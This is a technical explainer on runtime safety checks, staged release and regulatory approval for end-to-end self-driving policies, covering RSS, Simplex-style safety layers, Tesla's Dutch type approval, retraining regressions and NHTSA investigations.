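Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a well-known set of rules for such a check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned five common-sense rules into mathematics, including not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision. It can't prevent every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape a neighbour who swerves into it.

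The rule for following another vehicle assumes a bad case. The front car brakes hard, and the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a_{acc})^2}{2a_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a_{acc}$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at $a_{min}$ or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than $a_{max}$.

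Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The developer assumes a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by its own car and at most 8 m/s² by the car in front:

$$d_{min} = 7 + 0.25 + \frac{15^2}{8} - \frac{14^2}{16} = 23.1 \text{ m}$$

The check can repeat this calculation for the speeds and gaps in each proposed plan:

| Proposed plan | Gap | Required gap | Action |
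|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 14 m/s | 30 m | 23.1 m | Accept the plan |
| Speed up to 16 m/s over six seconds | Shrinks from 30 to 24 m | 32.1 m at the end | Remove the acceleration |
| Hold 14 m/s | 20 m | 23.1 m | Replace the plan with braking |

When the gap is already too short, RSS requires a "proper response", which means that after the response time, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. In the last row, if the car in front keeps its speed, slowing by about 0.7 m/s is enough, because the required gap shrinks quickly with speed. That takes about 0.2 seconds of braking, but passengers would feel a jolt if the car applied the full braking force at once. If another driver caused the short gap by cutting in, Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* calls for moderate braking.

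The proof that this works is by induction. The car sets off with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, so the same argument applies to the next unsafe moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified separate models of these rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane.

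The result holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a rear car that does no more than the rule requires will hit it at about 16 km/h. The developer could assume much harder braking by the front car, but the required gap would grow towards 35 metres, and other drivers would keep pulling into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, which is reasonable because they determine how much risk the car may impose on other people.

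The formula also assumes that the gap and the speeds are correct. If the list of vehicles comes from a network that has missed the car in front, the check will find no violation.

### Simplex and separate sensing

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor hands control to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe state. In a car, the end-to-end policy is the capable controller and the backup might only be able to brake.

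A monitor and a backup protect against the driving system's mistakes only if they don't make the same ones. They therefore need their own detection method, and preferably their own sensors. A second copy of the same network would repeat the first copy's errors. Separate sensors help most when they fail in different conditions. For example, dense fog can blind both a camera and a laser scanner but affects radar much less.

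Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, built on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector. The detector uses geometry instead of a neural network to find obstacles in lidar (laser range) data. Engineers can prove that it will detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

$$y \geq kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This limits how fast the car may go. With invented values of $k = 0.02$ and $b = 0.3$ metres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 90 centimetres high from 30 metres away, but one 50 centimetres high only from 10 metres. If the car takes 0.6 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 m/s², it can guarantee to stop for the taller obstacle from 57 km/h, but for the shorter one only from 29 km/h.

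Perception Simplex is very cautious because its lidar detector has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked beside the route. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. Safety-critical designs normally prohibit a safety layer from using output from the system it checks. Bansal and colleagues prove that doing so preserves the original guarantee if the output neither feeds the function the safety layer protects nor depends on it. Lane detection can meet this condition, but an earlier stage that processes images for the obstacle detector cannot, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the check.

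The design was tested in the CARLA simulator with TransFuser++, an end-to-end policy. The tests imitated a missed obstacle by recording the policy's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. Each system drove each scenario ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 10 | 10 |
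| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

The safety layer stopped the car in every run with an obstacle in its lane, and the lane information removed most of the needless stops. In the second scenario, the car finished in 10.5 seconds with the policy alone, compared with about 15 seconds in the runs it completed with either safety layer.

A second link sends information about an obstacle from the safety layer to the planner, which can then replan before the car has to brake. TransFuser++ has no input for this information, so the researchers tested the link with a different planner in nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet shown both links working in one system. To add the second link to an end-to-end policy, a developer would have to train the network to accept constraints from the safety layer.

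The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. It still holds if an obstacle is moving away, but not if a pedestrian is walking into the car's path, so it would not cover the van scene. The assumption about lanes is weaker than it looks because TransFuser++ finds lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so low sun could corrupt both at once even though neither output feeds the other. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that if both fail, their design gives less protection than Perception Simplex, because a wrong lane line can make the safety layer ignore a real obstacle.

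### A guard that reads the policy's own outputs

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) describes a less resource-intensive approach. Its guard uses the objects, road layout and planned path that the network already produces, along with radar returns. It applies five hand-written rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule sets a limit on the steering or on the combined throttle and brake command. If the policy's command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the closest command that satisfies all five rules.

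Several of the rules use the highest speed from which the car could still stop:

$$v_{stop} = \sqrt{2\,a_{brake}\,d}$$

where $d$ is the distance available. In the van scene, with assumed braking of 4 m/s² and no safety margin, the limit is 46 km/h when the pedestrian is 20 metres away. A car travelling at 40 km/h is below it, so the guard would not step in until she was about 15 metres away. A margin makes the guard act earlier, but also makes it act more often when the policy was about to brake anyway.

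The researchers attached the guard to TFv6 without retraining it and tested it on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and arrangements unfamiliar to the policy. They ran each route three times.

| Routes | Measure | Policy alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
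| Familiar | Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Unfamiliar | Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |

Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. Vehicle collisions fell from 4.7% to 3.3%, but that is only about four fewer in 300 runs and could easily be chance. The gain in success on unfamiliar routes is probably real, although the figures for the policy alone come from a public leaderboard rather than a matching run by the same team.

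However, the checks slowed the car. The share of routes on which it drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, whose scenarios the policy handles well, the driving score fell from 94.5 to 89. The researchers did not measure comfort.

The guard is only partly independent of the policy. Radar let the guard stop the car for a wall painted to look like open road, which the policy would have driven into. But the guard uses the policy's planned path to decide which obstacles matter, and the policy's outputs to recognise pedestrians and red lights, so if the policy misses a red light, the guard may miss it too. The guard also cannot find a new route, so when the policy planned to drive into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car and wait.

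### What manufacturers have built

Waymo is the clearest example of a driverless service with a runtime check. The company says a separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and overrides any that break a limit or risk a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, justifies this caution by saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

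Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says that it incorporates reinforcement learning, so a proof about fixed formulas would cover only part of it. In its 2025 description, Waymo also says that a single component of its foundation model generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. An assessor would need to determine whether one error in that component could both produce a dangerous plan and make the check miss it.

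NVIDIA sells a system with two complete software stacks, which it describes as a safety-certified perception and planning stack and an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo. A second planner is useful because it can offer an alternative route as well as brake. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also refers to "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo, but that phrase alone is not evidence that the checks use separate sensing.

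Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA describe in more detail how such a system could choose between trajectories. In their proposed design, a policy monitor estimates whether the scene is unlike the training data, and a safety evaluator checks trajectories using rules and physics. An arbitrator then picks the highest-confidence trajectory that passes both checks. The engineers note that the extra computation could cause delay.

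Mobileye has gone further towards separate systems. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), it said it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems. Its later design, reported in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, has a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, so the car fails only if at least two of them fail.

### The case against rules

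Developers adopted end-to-end training partly to escape hand-written rules, and a rule-based check brings some of them back. A podcast summary from the chip designer Arm contrasts Wayve's approach with "brittle rule-based systems", and Waymo criticises "brittle human priors". The worry is justified, because a rule that forbids crossing a solid line will trap the car behind a broken-down lorry, and a red-light rule will conflict with a police officer waving traffic through. In both situations, the check may block a correct decision by the network.

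Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that a developer can't add more data and "hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that is both end-to-end and functionally safe. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much control the rules should have.

Physical rules are much less likely than traffic rules to fail in unusual situations. Most traffic laws have exceptions, such as when a police officer is directing traffic, but the distance a car needs to stop is the same whatever the officer signals. Developers can therefore let the check override the network to prevent an imminent collision, and use milder responses to apparent traffic violations, such as slowing down or requesting another plan from the network. Because the network may still carry out some illegal manoeuvres, developers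 still have to test for them.

### The cost of a false alarm

If a check misclassifies a plastic bag as a solid object, the robotaxi may brake hard in moving traffic. Suppose it is travelling at 14 m/s, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. The robotaxi brakes to a stop at 6 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the robotaxi at about 31 km/h.

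A shorter intervention is much safer. If the check withdraws the braking command after half a second and the car then holds its lower speed, the gap behind shrinks by less than four metres before the driver behind reacts. Developers can also have the car brake gently at first and harder only as the evidence grows. Mobileye presents RSS as this kind of preventive system, which acts earlier than sudden emergency braking. Waiting for more evidence is also risky, because the car in the van scene has little time to start gently before it reaches the pedestrian.

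### Setting the threshold

Most checks brake only when the evidence of a hazard reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms. A developer can choose a threshold by estimating the harm from missed hazards and from false alarms.

Suppose that in 100 million kilometres the policy fails to respond to 100 real hazards. One in ten of those that the check also misses causes a serious injury, as does one false hard stop in 10,000. These figures are invented:

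| Evidence needed to brake | Hazards missed | False hard stops | Injuries from missed hazards | Injuries from false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 500 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 4.05 |
| Moderate | 10 | 8,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Weak | 5 | 60,000 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The example robotaxi service may cause at most 3.2 serious injuries over this distance, so only the moderate setting meets its limit. On these assumptions, preventing one missed hazard justifies up to 1,000 false stops. Lowering the required evidence from strong to moderate adds 250 false stops for each extra hazard caught, but lowering it from moderate to weak adds more than 10,000.

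The total isn't enough to choose a setting, because a missed hazard is more likely to injure a pedestrian, while a false stop is more likely to injure passengers or people in the car behind. The developer should also compare each setting with the separate limits for these groups and with its comfort targets. If an average ride is five kilometres, the moderate setting causes a false hard stop in one ride in 2,500, compared with about one in 330 for the weak setting.

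False alarms are common enough that the developer can count them on the road, by reviewing each moment during silent running when the check would have braked. Hazards that the policy misses are much rarer, so the developer has to create them, as Bansal and colleagues did by replaying commands from an empty road. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting what triggers a safety wrapper, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and rule violations. Without the number of interventions, a good crash record could hide that the policy has become worse and depends on the check to prevent crashes.

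### What an assessor can claim

A verified following-distance check supports the claim that the car will not run into the vehicle ahead, whatever the network proposes, if three conditions hold. The sensors must measure the gap and speeds accurately enough, the front vehicle must brake no harder than assumed, and the car's own brakes must deliver at least the minimum force. Engineers can test each condition without understanding the network. If the check uses no information from the network, this evidence also remains valid after retraining, unlike the evidence for Patiño Idarraga's guard, which relies on detections that retraining could change.

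A check can also reduce the testing that the policy needs. The example limit for turning across traffic was one collision in a million turns with an oncoming vehicle nearby, which took three million simulated turns to support. If the check catches at least 90% of the policy's dangerous turns, the policy can make up to one dangerous error in 100,000 turns and still meet the limit. Supporting that error rate takes about 300,000 turns without a dangerous error, and supporting the 90% catch rate takes 29 injected errors that the check catches without a miss. Each result has 95% confidence, so confidence in both together may be only 90%. The injected errors must also resemble the ones the policy makes, which is hard to establish.

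Passing the check doesn't show that a plan is safe from hazards that the rules leave out or the sensors can't detect. A following-distance rule, for example, does not make the car slow down for a van that might be hiding a pedestrian. Braking is also not always a safe replacement for a bad plan. If the check stops the robotaxi halfway through a turn, it may leave the car in the path of an oncoming vehicle. Here, either the check has to reject the plan before the car enters the oncoming lane, or a second planner has to be able to get the car out of that lane.

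## Approving, releasing and retraining the policy

Putting a car on the road requires more than a finished safety case. In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator investigates afterwards. A city that licenses taxis can add its own conditions. Under all these arrangements, developers usually release a driving policy in stages, because each stage produces evidence that the previous one could not.

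### Moving from one stage to the next

The example robotaxi service could start with 50 cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day. The thresholds below are invented.

| Stage | Reason to move on | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised rides | Replays of every takeover, without the driver's action, predict fewer injury crashes than human drivers have | A takeover prevents a kind of collision that the safety case left out |
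| Driverless rides in one district, by day, on dry roads | One million kilometres with at most one injury crash | A second injury crash, or a car that fails to bring itself to a safe stop |
| Night, then rain, then more districts | Track and simulator results for each new condition | More near misses per kilometre than in the conditions already allowed |

The 50 cars would take about 67 days to drive a million kilometres. A policy with three times the injury crash rate of the human drivers in the IIHS study would have a 77% chance of reaching two crashes in that distance, and one with a fifth of the human rate would have a 1.5% chance. The rule is therefore good at stopping a dangerous policy early, but passing it is weak evidence of safety, because a policy that matched human drivers would pass about three times in four.

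The developer should write down the reasons to stop before a release stage begins, since a team with a launch date can usually find a reason to dismiss a crash. Adding one condition at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a rise in near misses. If the cause of a serious failure is unknown, the developer may have to stop every car at once, because they all run the same network and could repeat the error.

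### London's two routes

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in robotaxis in London on 3 September 2026. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) describes two legal routes to such a service. Uber and Wayve used the older one, in which Transport for London (TfL) licenses the cars as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, be ready to intervene and stay legally responsible throughout the journey.

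The other route opened on 15 May, when part of the Automated Vehicles Act came into force. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency can now issue permits for passenger services with or without a human driver. By 4 September, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process.

*TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Caroline Russell, chair of the London Assembly's transport committee, as saying that TfL's decision covers a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles. Her committee still had questions about safeguarding passengers and did not expect TfL to consent to driverless operation yet.

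The trial limits the number of cars and requires a driver, but passengers can travel anywhere in London except to airports (Wayve, 2026). The policy will therefore encounter a wide range of streets but drive few kilometres on each. If all 15 cars drove 300 kilometres a day, they would cover about 1.6 million kilometres in a year. Even with no injury crashes, the upper bound on the injury-crash rate would be 1.8 per million kilometres, about twice the human rate in the American cities that the IIHS studied. The drivers' interventions and passengers' reports will be more informative than the crash count. However, passengers can switch to an ordinary ride before the car arrives, so the comfort reports will mostly come from people who were willing to ride in a trial car.

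Popa attributes the driver's presence to law rather than technology. The approval route the companies chose does require a driver, but that doesn't establish whether the system could have met the requirements of the driverless route.

### Regulation 171 and the Dutch exemption

Tesla's supervised system reached European customers by a different procedure. On 10 April 2026, RDW granted the system a European type approval, initially valid only in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be able to take over immediately.

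The main rules for such systems are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance that continuously steers and controls speed. It uses three levels of obligation. "Shall" marks requirements that a system must meet in every relevant test, and "shall aim to" marks those that circumstances may sometimes prevent it from meeting. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that are hard to check by testing, so the authority examines the design instead. Assessment combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after release.

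Two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), argue in *ADAS L2 developments* that end-to-end systems fit these rules badly because specific limits sometimes cannot practically be applied to them and traditional tests have limited repeatability. The concern about repeatability is sound, because small differences between two runs on a track can change a network's plan. The claim about limits needs qualifying, because a runtime check can impose a numerical limit on any network's output. The stronger argument is that a rigid limit would sometimes make the car drive worse.

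RDW therefore used Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer has to explain why the technology is incompatible with existing rules, describe its effects on safety, and present test results proving at least equivalent safety. RDW first identified the exemptions Tesla needed, then checked the evidence for each. It audited Tesla's safety management and safety concept, assessed the simulation tools, and tested the car on tracks and roads, including what the officials call a "driving behaviour exam".

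The exemption also went beyond changes to the UN rules that were already under way. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), amendments endorsed in January let a supervised car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The amended rules allow hands-off driving only on motorways, whereas the Dutch approval also allows it in towns.

### The tests and the objections

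RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing in 18 months, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Electrek (2026) adds that the whole programme included 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers, and that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements.

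In June, Reuters reported that independent researchers thought Tesla had given RDW misleading safety statistics. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW replied that its own experts had reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis, which compared test cars using the system in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked it but met European safety rules.

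This is a much better comparison than the one with the average American car. But RDW has not published the results, citing commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check them. People driving test cars may also have been more attentive than ordinary owners. In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance, but by June it said only "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires.

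ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* objects that no public evidence shows a benefit beyond that of compulsory crash-avoidance technology. It also points out that US authorities were investigating the American version. RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable because their software and functions differ. That is a good reason not to apply crash rates from one version to the other, but the two could still share a weakness, which RDW could test for by recreating the American failures on a track.

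In another letter, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC asks how RDW assessed over-reliance that develops over weeks or months. This is the hardest objection to answer before release, because drivers start to pay less attention only after they have used a reliable system for some time. RDW monitors the cars in use and now requires monthly instead of yearly reports.

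By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW, which did not define "relevant". Regulation 171 defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision while the system is on that causes an injury requiring medical assistance or deploys an airbag or similar protection. If RDW meant the same, the rate of such collisions for drivers and system together was below about one per eight million kilometres, at 95% confidence. That would be encouraging for supervised driving.

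The exemption has spread gradually. At a meeting in May, the EU's vehicle committee heard RDW's case without voting, and Nordic regulators raised questions about speeding, winter driving and the name "Full Self-Driving", according to *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (EV Magazine, 2026). Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. In November, RDW approved a request to reduce how far above the speed limit drivers can set the system, from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the maximum setting from 75 km/h to 55 km/h, which cuts the distance a car braking at 6 m/s² needs to stop from 36 metres to about 19. Drivers must also now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

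*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reported on 2 December that 12 EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval and the European Commission was preparing a decision for a committee meeting on 15 December. Approval across the EU needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of its population. The Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), a vote at the 15 December meeting is possible but not certain.

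### How fixing one scene can spoil another

The network that an authority approved will not stay the same for long. Suppose engineers retrain it to brake earlier in the van scene. One step of training changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error in that scene, $L_A$. The same step changes the error in a motorway merge, $L_B$, by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

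where $\eta$ is the size of the step and each gradient $\nabla L$ lists how the error in a scene responds to each weight. If the two scenes need the weights to move in broadly the same direction, the product of the gradients is positive and the merge improves too. If they need opposite changes, the product is negative and the merge gets worse. The car might now brake for a harmless shadow beside the slip road.

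Developers can reduce the damage from retraining by mixing merges and other old scenes into the new training data. They cannot include every scene, so they also need a regression suite, a set of scenarios that they run on every version to check whether anything has got worse. They should add a scenario to the suite for each failure found on the road, with variations in speed, light and position, and keep these scenarios out of training.

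The most informative comparison runs the old and new versions on identical scenes with the same random seeds. In this invented example, the scenes occur in the same proportions as in traffic:

| Scenario | Scenes | Old version's failures | New version's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following and queues | 60,000 | 120 | 60 |
| Merging | 25,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Turning across traffic | 14,000 | 70 | 50 |
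| Pedestrian from behind a van | 1,000 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100,000 | 300 | 200 |

The new version fails a third less often overall but three times as often with pedestrians. If one in ten pedestrian failures causes a serious injury, compared with one in 200 other failures, the expected number of serious injuries rises from 2.45 to 3.85. A developer who compared only the overall failure rates would release the version expected to cause more serious injuries.

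Testing both versions on the same scenes also shows whether a change could be due to chance. Suppose the new version fails 24 pedestrian scenes that the old one passed, and passes four that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, each of those 28 changes would be equally likely to be a new failure or a new pass, and the chance of 24 or more new failures would be about one in 11,000. A developer who compares 200 scenarios will see a few apparent declines by chance, so smaller changes need a second test on fresh scenes.

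### Limited rollout and rollback

The developer can next run the new version silently in cars that the old version is driving, then let it drive a small part of the fleet. If 25 of the service's 500 cars receive it, they will drive 7,500 kilometres a day. At a rate of two per thousand kilometres, they would normally have 15 harsh stops a day, so a doubling would show within a few days. At Waymo's rate, the same cars would have about one injury crash every 11 months. A limited rollout is therefore useful for catching frequent problems, but the developer still needs the regression suite for rare ones.

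To roll back to the previous network, the developer needs the whole previous release, including the controller, runtime check and camera settings tested with that network. Cars should switch versions while parked. Rolling back also restores the old version's faults. If engineers retrained the policy because it ran red lights, suspending the service or restoring the safety drivers may be safer than returning to the old version.

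In a supervised system, even a better version can cause trouble at first, because drivers learn where they usually need to intervene and an update can change those places without warning.

### Which changes need fresh approval

UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to assess and record whether each update affects an approved system. If it does, the approval authority may have to extend the approval or issue a new one. For a supervised system in the EU, the likely consequences are:

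| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| A fix to the music player | The manufacturer records that no approved function has changed |
| A lower speed cap | The authority assesses the change, and the approval may stand |
| Retrained weights | The manufacturer reassesses every approved function and exemption, and seeks an extension if any is affected |
| No supervising driver | The system needs approval under the rules for an ADS |

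The speed cap is a real example. According to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026), RDW concluded that the change would not harm the system's operation or the car's driving, and that the existing approval still applied. RDW did not amend the approval document but notified the nine other countries that had adopted the approval by then.

Retraining is harder to classify than lowering a speed cap. A manufacturer can explain why a lower cap affects only speed, but must test again to show that a retrained network still merges as it did before. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that work on how software updates affect Article 39 exemptions continues after approval.

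Regulation 171 provides for an identification number for approval-relevant software. The manufacturer defines this number, and under Regulation 156 it has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same number could therefore run networks with different weights, so investigators also need each network's fingerprint.

### Finding and fixing problems after release

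Monitoring has to include events that harmed nobody, because near misses can warn of a problem before anyone is injured. It also helps if someone other than the manufacturer monitors the system. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that by late November RDW had not needed to intervene over a relevant incident since April. That is reassuring only to the extent that the monthly reports would reveal a problem. ETSC complains that Europe has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, and the United States has an advantage here.

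In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with the company's supervised driving system after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, according to a Xinhua report carried in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injured people. In six crashes, the car ran a red light at a junction and hit another vehicle. Tesla updated its software that week, but an update does not end an investigation, because NHTSA still has to decide whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk and whether the remedy works. If the agency finds such a risk, it can seek a recall. In the United States, a software update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall even if the car downloads it at home.

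Outsiders can follow only part of this process. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records but questioned how much the public can learn from those records because they are redacted.

Investigations can also begin before anyone is hurt. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis, an estimated 1,000 vehicles, drive too fast past schools. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and on 9 October NHTSA opened a review, which lists no crashes, to decide whether to grant the petition. Because manufacturers certify their own cars, this scrutiny starts when the cars are already carrying passengers. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit on 3 September, the day the Cybercab entered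 service. The agency is examining how Tesla certified a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and how far the certification depended on deciding that some federal standards did not apply.

A developer facing a complaint like the one about school zones should first search the fleet's recordings for similar events, since three videos are too few to estimate how common the fault is. After correcting it, the developer has to count how often cars pass through active school zones as well as how often they commit violations. If 500 cars each pass through four active school zones a day, 15 days without a violation would show that the rate is below one in 10,000 passes, at 95% confidence. The regression suite also has to show that the cars have not started slowing down unnecessarily when school zones are inactive, such as at midnight.

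Waymo's experience with school buses shows why a fix needs rechecking on the road. In late 2025, NHTSA investigated reports that Waymo's cars had passed buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo updated its software and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. But Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, reported further violations after the update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.
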